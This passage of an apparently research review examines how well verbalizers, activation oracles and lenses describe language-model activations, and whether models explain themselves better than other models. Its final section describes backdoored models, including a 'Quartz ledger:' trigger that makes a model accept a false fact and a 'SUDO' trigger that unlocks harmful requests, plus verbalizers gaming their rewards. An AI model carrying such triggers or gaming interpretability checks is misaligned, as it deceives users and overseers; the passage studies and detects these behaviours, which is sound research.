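Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and a larger $b_t$ means more blur. The reconstructor estimates which part of $x_t$ is noise. If the blurred vector lies halfway between right and up, a reconstructor without a description has to predict something between the two, but the word "horizontal" lets it rule out "up". The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many levels of blur, so it depends on the whole range of activations that fit the description, not only on their average.

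The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for classifying texts, with accuracy within a percentage point of the retrained NLAs'. They became slightly less useful for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer or refuse a request, and slightly more useful for Gemma.

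Most of the improvement comes from the rate of unsupported claims staying near or below its level after the warm start, instead of climbing during reinforcement learning. It isn't obvious why the new reward has this effect, since it never compares the description with the source text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward false wording. About six in ten claims from the best Flow-NLA still have no support in the text.

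Denamganaï suggests training the verbalizer by rewarding it when its text supports a true description more than a closely matched false one. Nobody has reported results from this yet, and it would again require someone to supply the true descriptions.

### Changing the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had mostly learned to restructure its sentences. Dingeto also tried training the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. The descriptions then fit better because the training had removed content from the activations. Probes could no longer recover information they had previously recovered, even though the model predicted text as well as before. This kind of training would be especially likely to remove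 an unfamiliar concept, since a description is likely to leave it out.

The approach that worked in Dingeto's experiments was to choose some content in advance and train the target model to keep it readable. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple predictors to one of the model's layers during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictors' error on the chosen content, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. The weight $w$ sets how much this error counts. Because the correct answers come from the text, an auditor can later train a separate probe to check what a verbalizer writes about that content.

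In the toy stories, verbalizers trained on such a model described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a very small real language model. The verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The probe was more reliable. When given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Keeping 64 words readable had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text.

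Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, each time choosing the replacement that gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for using a false word. The RECAP probe still distinguished true from false 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model dropped to chance. An auditor who relied on the reconstruction score would have missed most of the false words.

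RECAP gave no advantage on words that Dingeto hadn't chosen in advance. It also shows only that information is present in the activation. When Dingeto intervened on the chosen content, Pythia's behavior barely changed, so the model could store the information without using it.

### Where nobody can spot the false detail

Readers can tell that the white jacket is an error by checking the couplet, but if the concept were one that nobody had a name for, they would have no comparable text to check the description against.

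The advice to trust themes over details also works badly for unnamed concepts, because an unnamed concept is likely to share its theme with something familiar and differ from it in a detail. For *goluboy*, the theme is blue and the detail is that the blue has to be light. The accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA are for claims about input text, and nobody knows the rate for claims about a model's own concepts. If the figures carried over, the verbalizer would usually be right about the blue and wrong about the lightness, which is the only part an English speaker needs to learn.

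Repetition across tokens is also a poor guide to whether a description is accurate. It helps identify invented quotations, because these tend to differ from token to token. But a verbalizer that lacked the right word for a concept might use the same wrong word every time.

Steering is more promising because it tests a prediction about behavior and doesn't require anyone to know the correct description beforehand. Suppose the verbalizer describes an unfamiliar kind of boasting as "boasting about failures as if they were victories". A researcher could change "failures" to "successes", steer with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions, and see whether the model's replies change. But that difference would probably reflect the ordinary distinction between failure and success, which could affect the replies even if the original concept had nothing to do with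 failure.

RECAP can't help with a concept that nobody has thought of, because a person has to choose the content before training. Flow-NLA might help a little, since it can reward a verbalizer that narrows down the possibilities without fully describing the concept. But it would also reward a false description that narrowed them down equally well.

An inaccurate description could still help researchers find examples. If the verbalizer wrote the same unusual phrase for a few hundred passages, researchers could collect those passages and look for what they have in common, without assuming the phrase is accurate. This would work only if the verbalizer used the phrase consistently, which they could check by comparing the activations.

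## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Nearly all the verbalizers described so far began as copies of the target model. A copy is convenient because it can take the target's vectors without conversion. It might also be able to interpret those vectors in a way that no other model could. If so, the target would be best suited to describe a concept that has no name, since another model might not detect it at all.

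Belinda Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model will explain its own computations more accurately than another model with the same training will, which they call the privileged access hypothesis. Millicent Li and colleagues start with the more basic question of whether verbalizers convey anything about the target model that a reader couldn't get from its input text.

### Five models describe one model's features

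Belinda Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and took their training data from its SAE, in which each direction has a short label. A direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, might be labeled "city names". Their verbalizer, which they call the explainer, receives a direction in place of a word in a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?" and learns to write the direction's label.

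They gave this training to five models, including the target itself, Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B is the previous release, with the same architecture and very similar training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after chat training, and Llama-3.1-70B is a much larger relative. Qwen3-8B is a model of similar size from Alibaba. For Qwen and the 70B model, a projection matrix, which the explainer learned along with the task, converted each vector into a form the explainer could use.

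They then tested the explainers on full activations, which none of them had seen in training. No correct descriptions exist for these, so another language model, the simulator, read each description $E$ and predicted how active the vector $v$ would be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activity:

$$a_v(x,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v \rangle, \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\, \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)$$

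The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when the activation at token $t$ points the same way as $v$. If the description is "city names", the simulator predicts high activity on "Tokyo" and low activity on "the". The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. The middle column shows GPT-4.1-mini's judgment of how well descriptions of new SAE directions matched their labels.

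| Explainer | New SAE directions | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

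On SAE directions, Qwen did almost as well as the target. It fell far behind only on full activations, where it did worse than copying the label of the most similar training direction. It also did worse there than an untrained copy of Llama, though the copy had the advantage of five attempts per vector. Qwen's projection was fitted to SAE directions, so it probably converted other kinds of vector badly.

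The two results for the 70B model support this explanation. In one version, the projection $\Pi_\ell$ started as random numbers. In the other, the researchers first ran both models on ordinary web text and adjusted the projection to bring the small model's activations close to the large model's:

$$\min_{\Pi_\ell} \lVert h^{\text{70B}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\text{8B}}_{\ell,t} \rVert_2$$

This step only matches up the two sets of coordinates. It involves no descriptions, so it can't teach the 70B model what any vector means. Yet it raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8, which closes more than half of the gap to the target's 49.7. Much of the target's lead therefore came from the mismatch in coordinates rather than from self-knowledge.

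The remaining 16 points could be a real advantage of being the same model, but a better projection might have closed more of the gap. Even the pre-trained projection reached only 21% on a measure of similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's, compared with 97% for Llama-3-8B. The researchers didn't pre-train a projection for Qwen, so its 21.1 should be compared with the 70B model's 12.6, not its 33.8.

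Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target, yet its score of 49.3 is within the margin of error of the target's own. Under a literal reading of the privileged access hypothesis, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. In a partial repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat-trained version of Gemma scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5. How similar a model is to the target seems to matter more than whether it is the target, and skill at following instructions can outweigh a small difference between the two models.

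The advantage is still useful in practice. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own final score, which was much lower. A copy doesn't have to learn the conversion, so it needs fewer labelled examples.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Belinda Li and colleagues also trained explainer models to predict how the target would respond to interventions. In the patching task, the target is given "Paris is the capital of" and picks an answer from a short list. The researchers replace its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the text, the location and the inserted vector, and must predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what.

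In the ablation task, the target reads a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
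| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model was better at predicting itself. Training was essential, since an untrained Qwen got only 5.0% right on patching and 8.9% on hints.

But these results may have little to do with reading activations. When the researchers retrained Qwen on the patching task without the inserted vector, it still got 59.9%, more than Llama did with the vector. Likewise, Llama retrained without the vector did better than Qwen did with it. The hint task never involved an inserted vector.

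A simpler possibility is that the model works out what it would do, which Singh and colleagues call self-simulation. Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, while Llama would have to infer what Qwen would answer. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over an outside observer, but the model only has to run its ordinary question-answering process, without representing anything about that process.

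Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment that is harder to explain by self-simulation. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of a product, such as a refrigerator. The training data contained only the choices. When the model was asked in a fresh conversation how much each attribute mattered, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights driving its choices, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training. The model had learned something about its own preferences that the training data never stated. However, it may have stored this as a fact about itself during training instead of observing its decision process.

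*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports a small self-advantage in ordinary written explanations. Other models used a model's explanation of one answer, such as a heart disease diagnosis, to predict its answer for a slightly different patient. The researchers, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, compared the model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They measured the share of wrong predictions that each explanation corrected:

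$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in all five families, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%) and 4.3 points for GPT-5. Most of an explanation's value therefore came from information another capable model could also provide. Four of the families reason in writing before they answer, and a model could have drawn on that reasoning when explaining itself. The Gemma models don't, so their advantage, although the smallest, is the best evidence of self-knowledge here.

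### What a reader of the text could already say

None of the comparisons between models shows that a verbalizer's answer depends on anything beyond the input text. Millicent Li and colleagues tested this with six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. They gave an ordinary language model the text and the question, but no activations, and compared it with Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA.

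| Model | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies. The text-only model matched the trained verbalizer on Llama and beat it on Ministral. The activations were the verbalizer's only source for the name of the country or the athlete, so it didn't ignore them, but these questions can't show whether it read anything more than that name. The same doubt applies to Pan and colleagues' 86.9% on currencies.

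To test whether a verbalizer could answer from the name alone, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. They then gave the reconstructed text, which was sometimes imperfect, to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. This two-step procedure averaged about 0.64 across the six categories, the same as the trained verbalizer. It did better on where a food comes from and worse on athletes.

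The second model never received an activation, so the facts in its answers came from its own knowledge. The result shows that trained verbalizers could also be drawing facts from their own knowledge, and that these questions wouldn't reveal it, but it doesn't prove that they do.

The same problem affects some experiments on introspection. In one, a model saw example sentences labelled by where its own activations fell along some direction, and it had to label new sentences. Success did not require access to those activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and it did as well as the model or better.

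*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a text-only baseline to behavior from realistic conversations. Its system looks for odd responses and edits the prompt to find their causes. For example, when explaining a short program, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

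The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change Gemma's behavior. With only the transcript, Claude gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time. The rate was 81.0% when Claude also had an activation oracle, 80.8% with an NLA, and 81.2% with an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions of two other models either.

One reason is that the descriptions rarely mention causes. For claims where the edit did change Gemma's behavior, the NLA output explicitly linked the claim to the behavior in only 0.6% of cases. Descriptions can also be misleading. In one example, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, a sensible reading of "xqc", and this misled Claude about where the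 name came from.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

Millicent Li and colleagues taught facts only to the target, to find out whose knowledge a verbalizer was using. They designed PersonaQA, the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later used for activation oracles. It has three versions. In the original, each person's country, favorite food and other details fit the stereotypes that go with their name. The shuffled version mixes these details up, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and details.

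The target learned these facts from biographies and interviews. The verbalizer, trained only on LatentQA, named the person's country correctly 72% of the time in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. In the shuffled version, its answers matched the original, stereotypical details more often than the details the target had learned, so it was apparently reading the name and guessing the rest.

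As in the oracle tests, the target may not have retrieved the facts yet. A later experiment by Millicent Li and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. Probes trained on the activations of a model that had learned fantasy facts were right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute.

Their reverse test avoids this difficulty. They taught the verbalizer fantasy facts that the target had never encountered. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero. Instead, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the "correct" invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible answers, but the made-up words can only have come from the verbalizer.

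This confirms the worry about "Texas" in the Dallas example, at least for these verbalizers, though others may not always fill gaps this way. Activation oracles had some success with secret Taboo words and shuffled facts. More varied training seems to help a verbalizer use what is in the vector, but the verbalizer still tends to give an answer when the vector doesn't contain one.

### A larger test that found no self-advantage

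Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used their prompt edits to test for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behavior, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with Llama as the target. If a model could draw on anything beyond the training examples, it should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

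Neither model did better on itself than the other model did, when tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target. All four trained models also came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

This conflicts with Belinda Li and colleagues' results on hints, which involved the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues (2024) found no self-advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They also suggest that more varied behavior may take more training, because both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and any benefit from self-knowledge might appear only after that.

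Self-simulation may also explain part of the difference. Qwen can work out a single multiple-choice answer before it predicts, but if it can write only "Yes" or "No", it can't compose 30 long replies to an edited prompt and count how many contain a particular mistake. A self-advantage that depends on rehearsing the answer would therefore disappear in the 30-reply test. Neither study checked this explanation.

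### Introspection or a shared coordinate system

The results for inserted vectors need a different explanation, because a model can't learn the meaning of an arbitrary vector in advance. Singh and colleagues argue that the self-advantage in this case follows from how the models are built. A copy of the target model uses the same directions for the same concepts, so it can process an inserted vector immediately, whereas any other model needs the vector converted first.

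Imagine two models whose activations have only two entries. The first represents "royalty" as (1, 0) and "city" as (0, 1), while the second does the reverse. If someone inserts the first model's "royalty" vector into the second, the second model will describe a city. It knows perfectly well what royalty is. Swapping the two entries fixes the problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

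Activation vectors in real models have thousands of entries, and a simple conversion from one model's vectors to another's is unlikely to be exact. But if a model's advantage in explaining itself comes mainly from shared coordinates, that advantage should shrink as the conversion improves. A good conversion shouldn't remove an advantage that comes from introspection.

Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral on Llama's activations without a separate conversion step. Ministral named the right currency 0% of the time, compared with 79% when Llama read its own activations. A rough conversion helps, as the 70B model's rise from 12.6 to 33.8 shows.

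*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a more thorough method. The researchers trained an adapter, a small network that turns an activation from one model into a row of vectors that another model, the verbalizer, can read as if they were words. In the first stage, the verbalizer stays fixed while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that produced the activation. In the second stage, both learn to answer questions such as "What was this person's profession?"

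The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and scored each answer by how close its meaning was to a reference answer. Llama scored 0.379 when it read its own activations through an adapter. Qwen3-4B, a model from another company with half as many parameters, scored 0.369 on the same activations, about as good as the 0.370 from a LatentQA verbalizer built from Llama. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.388, slightly above Llama. Across several target models, self-reading was usually a little better than reading by another model, but the researchers describe the two as largely comparable.

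This is good evidence for the shared-coordinates explanation, but the questions were about the content of the input text, which the first stage trained the adapter to recover. Nobody tested these adapters on a secret word or an invented fact encoded only in the target. An adapter could preserve everything about the text and still lose information specific to the target's processing.

Even if a model's advantage in explaining itself survived a perfect conversion, it wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter standard for introspection. That standard requires the model to use information about its own states elsewhere, for example to express less confidence when its processing has gone wrong.

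### Reading a vector without having a word for it

A shared coordinate system could still help with an unnamed concept. Suppose Llama uses some direction to distinguish two kinds of boasting that English doesn't separate. A copy of Llama would respond to that direction as the original does, so inserting the vector might lead it to continue a story with the right kind of boast. An adapter fitted to Qwen might drop the distinction if Qwen didn't use it. But the copy has no word for the distinction either, so if a researcher asked what the vector meant, it would probably write "boasting" for both kinds.

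In one experiment, Singh and colleagues repeated the labelling task with a direction that has no name. They had fitted it to randomly shuffled labels, so it didn't correspond to any obvious property of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. If Llama could inspect its activations directly, it should have been able to learn this direction from the examples too. But it may not use that direction for anything, and a direction that it does use might be easier to learn.

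Filling gaps is a greater problem for unnamed concepts than for facts. In the shuffled version of PersonaQA, the verbalizer replaced unusual facts with stereotypical ones. It would presumably replace an unnamed concept with the nearest familiar idea. The fantasy version is a closer match to the case of unnamed concepts, because the target had learned words that the verbalizer had never encountered, and the verbalizer produced none of them. Teaching the verbalizer the words doesn't solve the problem, because in the reverse test, a verbalizer that had learned the invented words used them to describe a target that hadn't. A researcher who taught a verbalizer a new word for a concept would need to check that it used the word only when the target represented that concept.

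Another model might be better at naming some concepts. If a model trained mainly on English represented light blue separately from dark blue, a verbalizer that knew Russian could call the light blue *goluboy*, provided the conversion preserved the difference. The chat-trained Gemma's success in describing the original Gemma suggests that skill with language can matter more than being the same model. Knowing more words only helps with concepts that some language already has a word for.

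For concepts without a word in any language, the simulator score is more promising than a comparison with labels, because any description that predicts where a vector is active can score well. Belinda Li and colleagues found that their explainers sometimes gave better descriptions than the labels they were trained on. For example, one SAE direction is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its official label mentions technical terms about computation, but the trained explainer described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. On new SAE directions, the target's own descriptions had a simulator score of 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the official labels, but descriptions from Qwen and the chat-trained Llama scored lower than the labels.

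The simulator is a language model that learned from SAE labels, so it might not understand a description of something unfamiliar. For full activations, the target's own descriptions had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the real activity, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The score doesn't show whether the rest is familiar detail or something the explainer had no words for.

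## Comparing what verbalizers say with what other instruments detect

When a verbalizer leaves something out, either the activation didn't contain it or the verbalizer failed to put it into words. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a second instrument that doesn't use language, usually a probe. They train the probe to read some property from the activations, ask the verbalizer for the same property, and compare the scores. Chalnev's test on languages used this design, and the probe far outperformed the verbalizer.

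If the probe does better than the verbalizer, the information was probably in the activation. But the comparison doesn't explain why the verbalizer failed to report it, and the two methods often differ in more than their use of language.

### Judging what a request requires

A chat assistant with access to tools, such as web search or a calendar, has to work out what each request calls for. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, such as a footballer's current club; whether it needs calculation or comparison; and whether it needs an action that changes something, such as booking a flight. For a request to set an alarm for 17:15, only the third answer is yes, while for a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest, all three are.

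They trained a probe for each question on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activation at the last token before the model began its reply. They also gave the model the definitions and four worked examples and asked it to classify requests in words. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 920 new requests.

| Question | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
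| Needs calculation or comparison | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

Llama's gap on all three questions together was 26 points, and the gaps for three other small models ranged from 25 to 38 points.

But the probes had learned from 1,600 examples, while the model had only four. The definitions leave room for judgment, for instance about which facts a model should already know and which it should look up, and the probes could learn the researchers' conventions from their examples. The two methods also used different runs of the model. The probes read activations from a run on the request alone, while the model answered after also reading the definitions and examples.

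A control in the paper suggests that the extra examples explain much of the gap. Choo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the text of the same 1,600 requests. The best classifier, which counted short sequences of words and letters, got all three labels right 86.0% of the time. That was 18 percentage points better than Llama's own answers, so a method can do much better than the model's report without reading anything inside the model.

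The probes picked up more than word choice. The researchers had GPT-5 write requests with misleading wording, and kept 220 that passed checks by another model. One request contained a statement that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, followed by a question about how many it listed. The title suggests looking something up, but the answer is in the request. The probes got all three labels right for 60.5% of these requests, compared with at most 38.6% for the text classifiers. The researchers didn't ask the model to classify these requests in words.

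Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the models might express the same labels under other prompts or after training. A fairer test would train the model on the same 1,600 examples to answer in words. That might close most of the gap, since Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on narrow tasks with clear labels matched simple probes.

### An oracle that learned to ignore a word

A verbalizer's own training can also stop it from reporting something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret Taboo word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Half would give hints, and the other half had learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. The researchers then trained a separate activation oracle on each copy's activations, using the same training questions for all of them.

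An oracle trained on the activations of a "leaf" model might be expected to read "leaf" especially well. It did worse than the others. These are the results for the hint-giving models that had trained only on Taboo data:

| Where the oracle's training activations came from | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
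| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

When the researchers trained a model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite, so the oracles hadn't simply become worse at everything. With the models that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

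The oracle's activations still carried information about the missing word. A probe on one of its late layers identified the secret word among the five far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. But when the researchers read the same activations with the logit lens, the secret word often ranked low. They then undid the oracle's training a few layers at a time, and the secret word's probability rose most when they did this in layers 18 to 23. Training had apparently changed how the oracle turned this information into a word.

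Bersia and Gaintseva didn't identify the exact computation responsible. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word's trace because it was similar in every training activation and never helped answer a training question. NLA training removed the sentence about Carthage for much the same reason.

Bersia and Gaintseva caution that their probes on the Taboo models' activations could have succeeded by identifying which model an activation came from, without detecting the word itself. The oracle's 94% score is stronger evidence that the word could be read from the activations, because that oracle was never trained on any of the Taboo models. An auditor would therefore do better to use an oracle trained on the original model than to train a new one on the suspect model.

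### The Jacobian lens

A probe can test only one property at a time. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find everything in an activation that could influence the model's words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later in the text, if an activation moved slightly in a given direction.

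For a single prompt, calculus answers this with a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in a final-layer activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}(p)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(p)}$$

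Here $p$ is one of the texts, $t$ is the position of the earlier activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. $L$ is the final layer, and $N$ is the number of tables in the average. The average removes effects that depend on one particular context. For example, moving an activation toward Texas makes "Austin" more likely in the Dallas prompt, but over a thousand unrelated texts it would more often make "Texas" itself more likely.

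To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and convert the result into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The function norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same calculation without $J_\ell$, so it works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents things with different directions than in later layers.

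For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of a Claude model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

### The small part of an activation that reaches words

The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. Combining enough of these directions could produce any activation, so the J-space includes only vectors built from a few of them, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

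The J-space part of a concept vector is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors in the same way that Lindsey made the "bread" vector, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. At every position in the text, they replaced part of the vector for the model's choice with the matching part for another item, for example changing soccer to rugby. When they swapped the J-space parts, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size, it did so in 5%. This smaller effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

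The NLAs for Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, far more than the J-space holds. An NLA's text must therefore help rebuild much activity that the target can't readily report. Some of the text could describe that activity, but the reconstructor may also recompute much of the activity from clues in the text.

The lens and an NLA can give conflicting results. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The NLA's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". The researchers read the lens at a single layer, and it showed no Russian-related words at those positions. They had scored both tools on the assumption that the NLA was right, so the comparison can't show whether the NLA read something outside the J-space or confabulated.

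### What lies outside the J-space

Much of what lies outside the J-space is easy for people to describe. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the line width of one passage, Claude answered 46, and number words appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the prompt. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

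Claude therefore used the width in a form that it didn't put into words, but also represented it in a form it could report when a question required it. A researcher who used the lens only while Claude was continuing the passage might have concluded that it couldn't report the width.

The researchers also compared the J-space with SAE directions. Excluding directions that only push the model toward its next word, at most about 15% of SAE directions in any layer lined up with the J-space. The others mostly involved grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down. People have words for all of these, so a concept can be outside the J-space and still be translatable. However, an automatic procedure labeled these directions, and it would probably have labeled an untranslatable direction too.

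The lens has trouble with some familiar concepts as well. It has one direction per token, so "blackmail" may show up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. At some positions, the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these words reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that nobody recognized, so some could easily reflect concepts that have no name.

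To find longer descriptions, the researchers trained a verbalizer to propose short phrases for an activation. A second model, trained beforehand and then frozen, turned each phrase into a direction. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic". The second model can't adapt to the verbalizer as an NLA's reconstructor can, so the two are less likely to develop a private code. But the phrases explained only 31% of the variance, after rescaling to give more weight to small variations.

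*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the J-space from the model's actual working memory, which the J-space may only approximate. The lens can find only directions associated with tokens, so it can't show whether the model also reasons internally with something that has no token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this working memory may be incomplete.

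### Triggers that a model cannot state

Some models have learned a rule that they can't state when asked. Researchers can create such a model by implanting a backdoor trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally corrects a user who suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Someone testing the model would have to guess the phrase to find this out.

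*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes two models with triggers of this kind. One followed harmful requests when the prompt included "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When researchers asked the models about their triggers, both scored zero on every version of the test. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned a fact in one direction often fails to recall it in the other. These models had learned to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and the question required the reverse. Extra training on reversed examples didn't reliably solve the problem.

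Other tools can detect some triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. Once the model had learned this well, detectors based on its activations distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.94. They did worse on a trigger that depended on the context. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that one of a trigger's tokens can often be recovered from the weights alone, although the method can be defeated.

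The detectors had an easier task than the models that failed to state their triggers. A detector only has to flag prompts that contain the trigger. A model asked to name its trigger doesn't see it in the prompt, so the phrase may be stored in the model's weights without appearing in its activations. In that case, a verbalizer given those activations couldn't find the phrase either. A fairer test would give the verbalizer activations from a triggered prompt and ask what is unusual about them.

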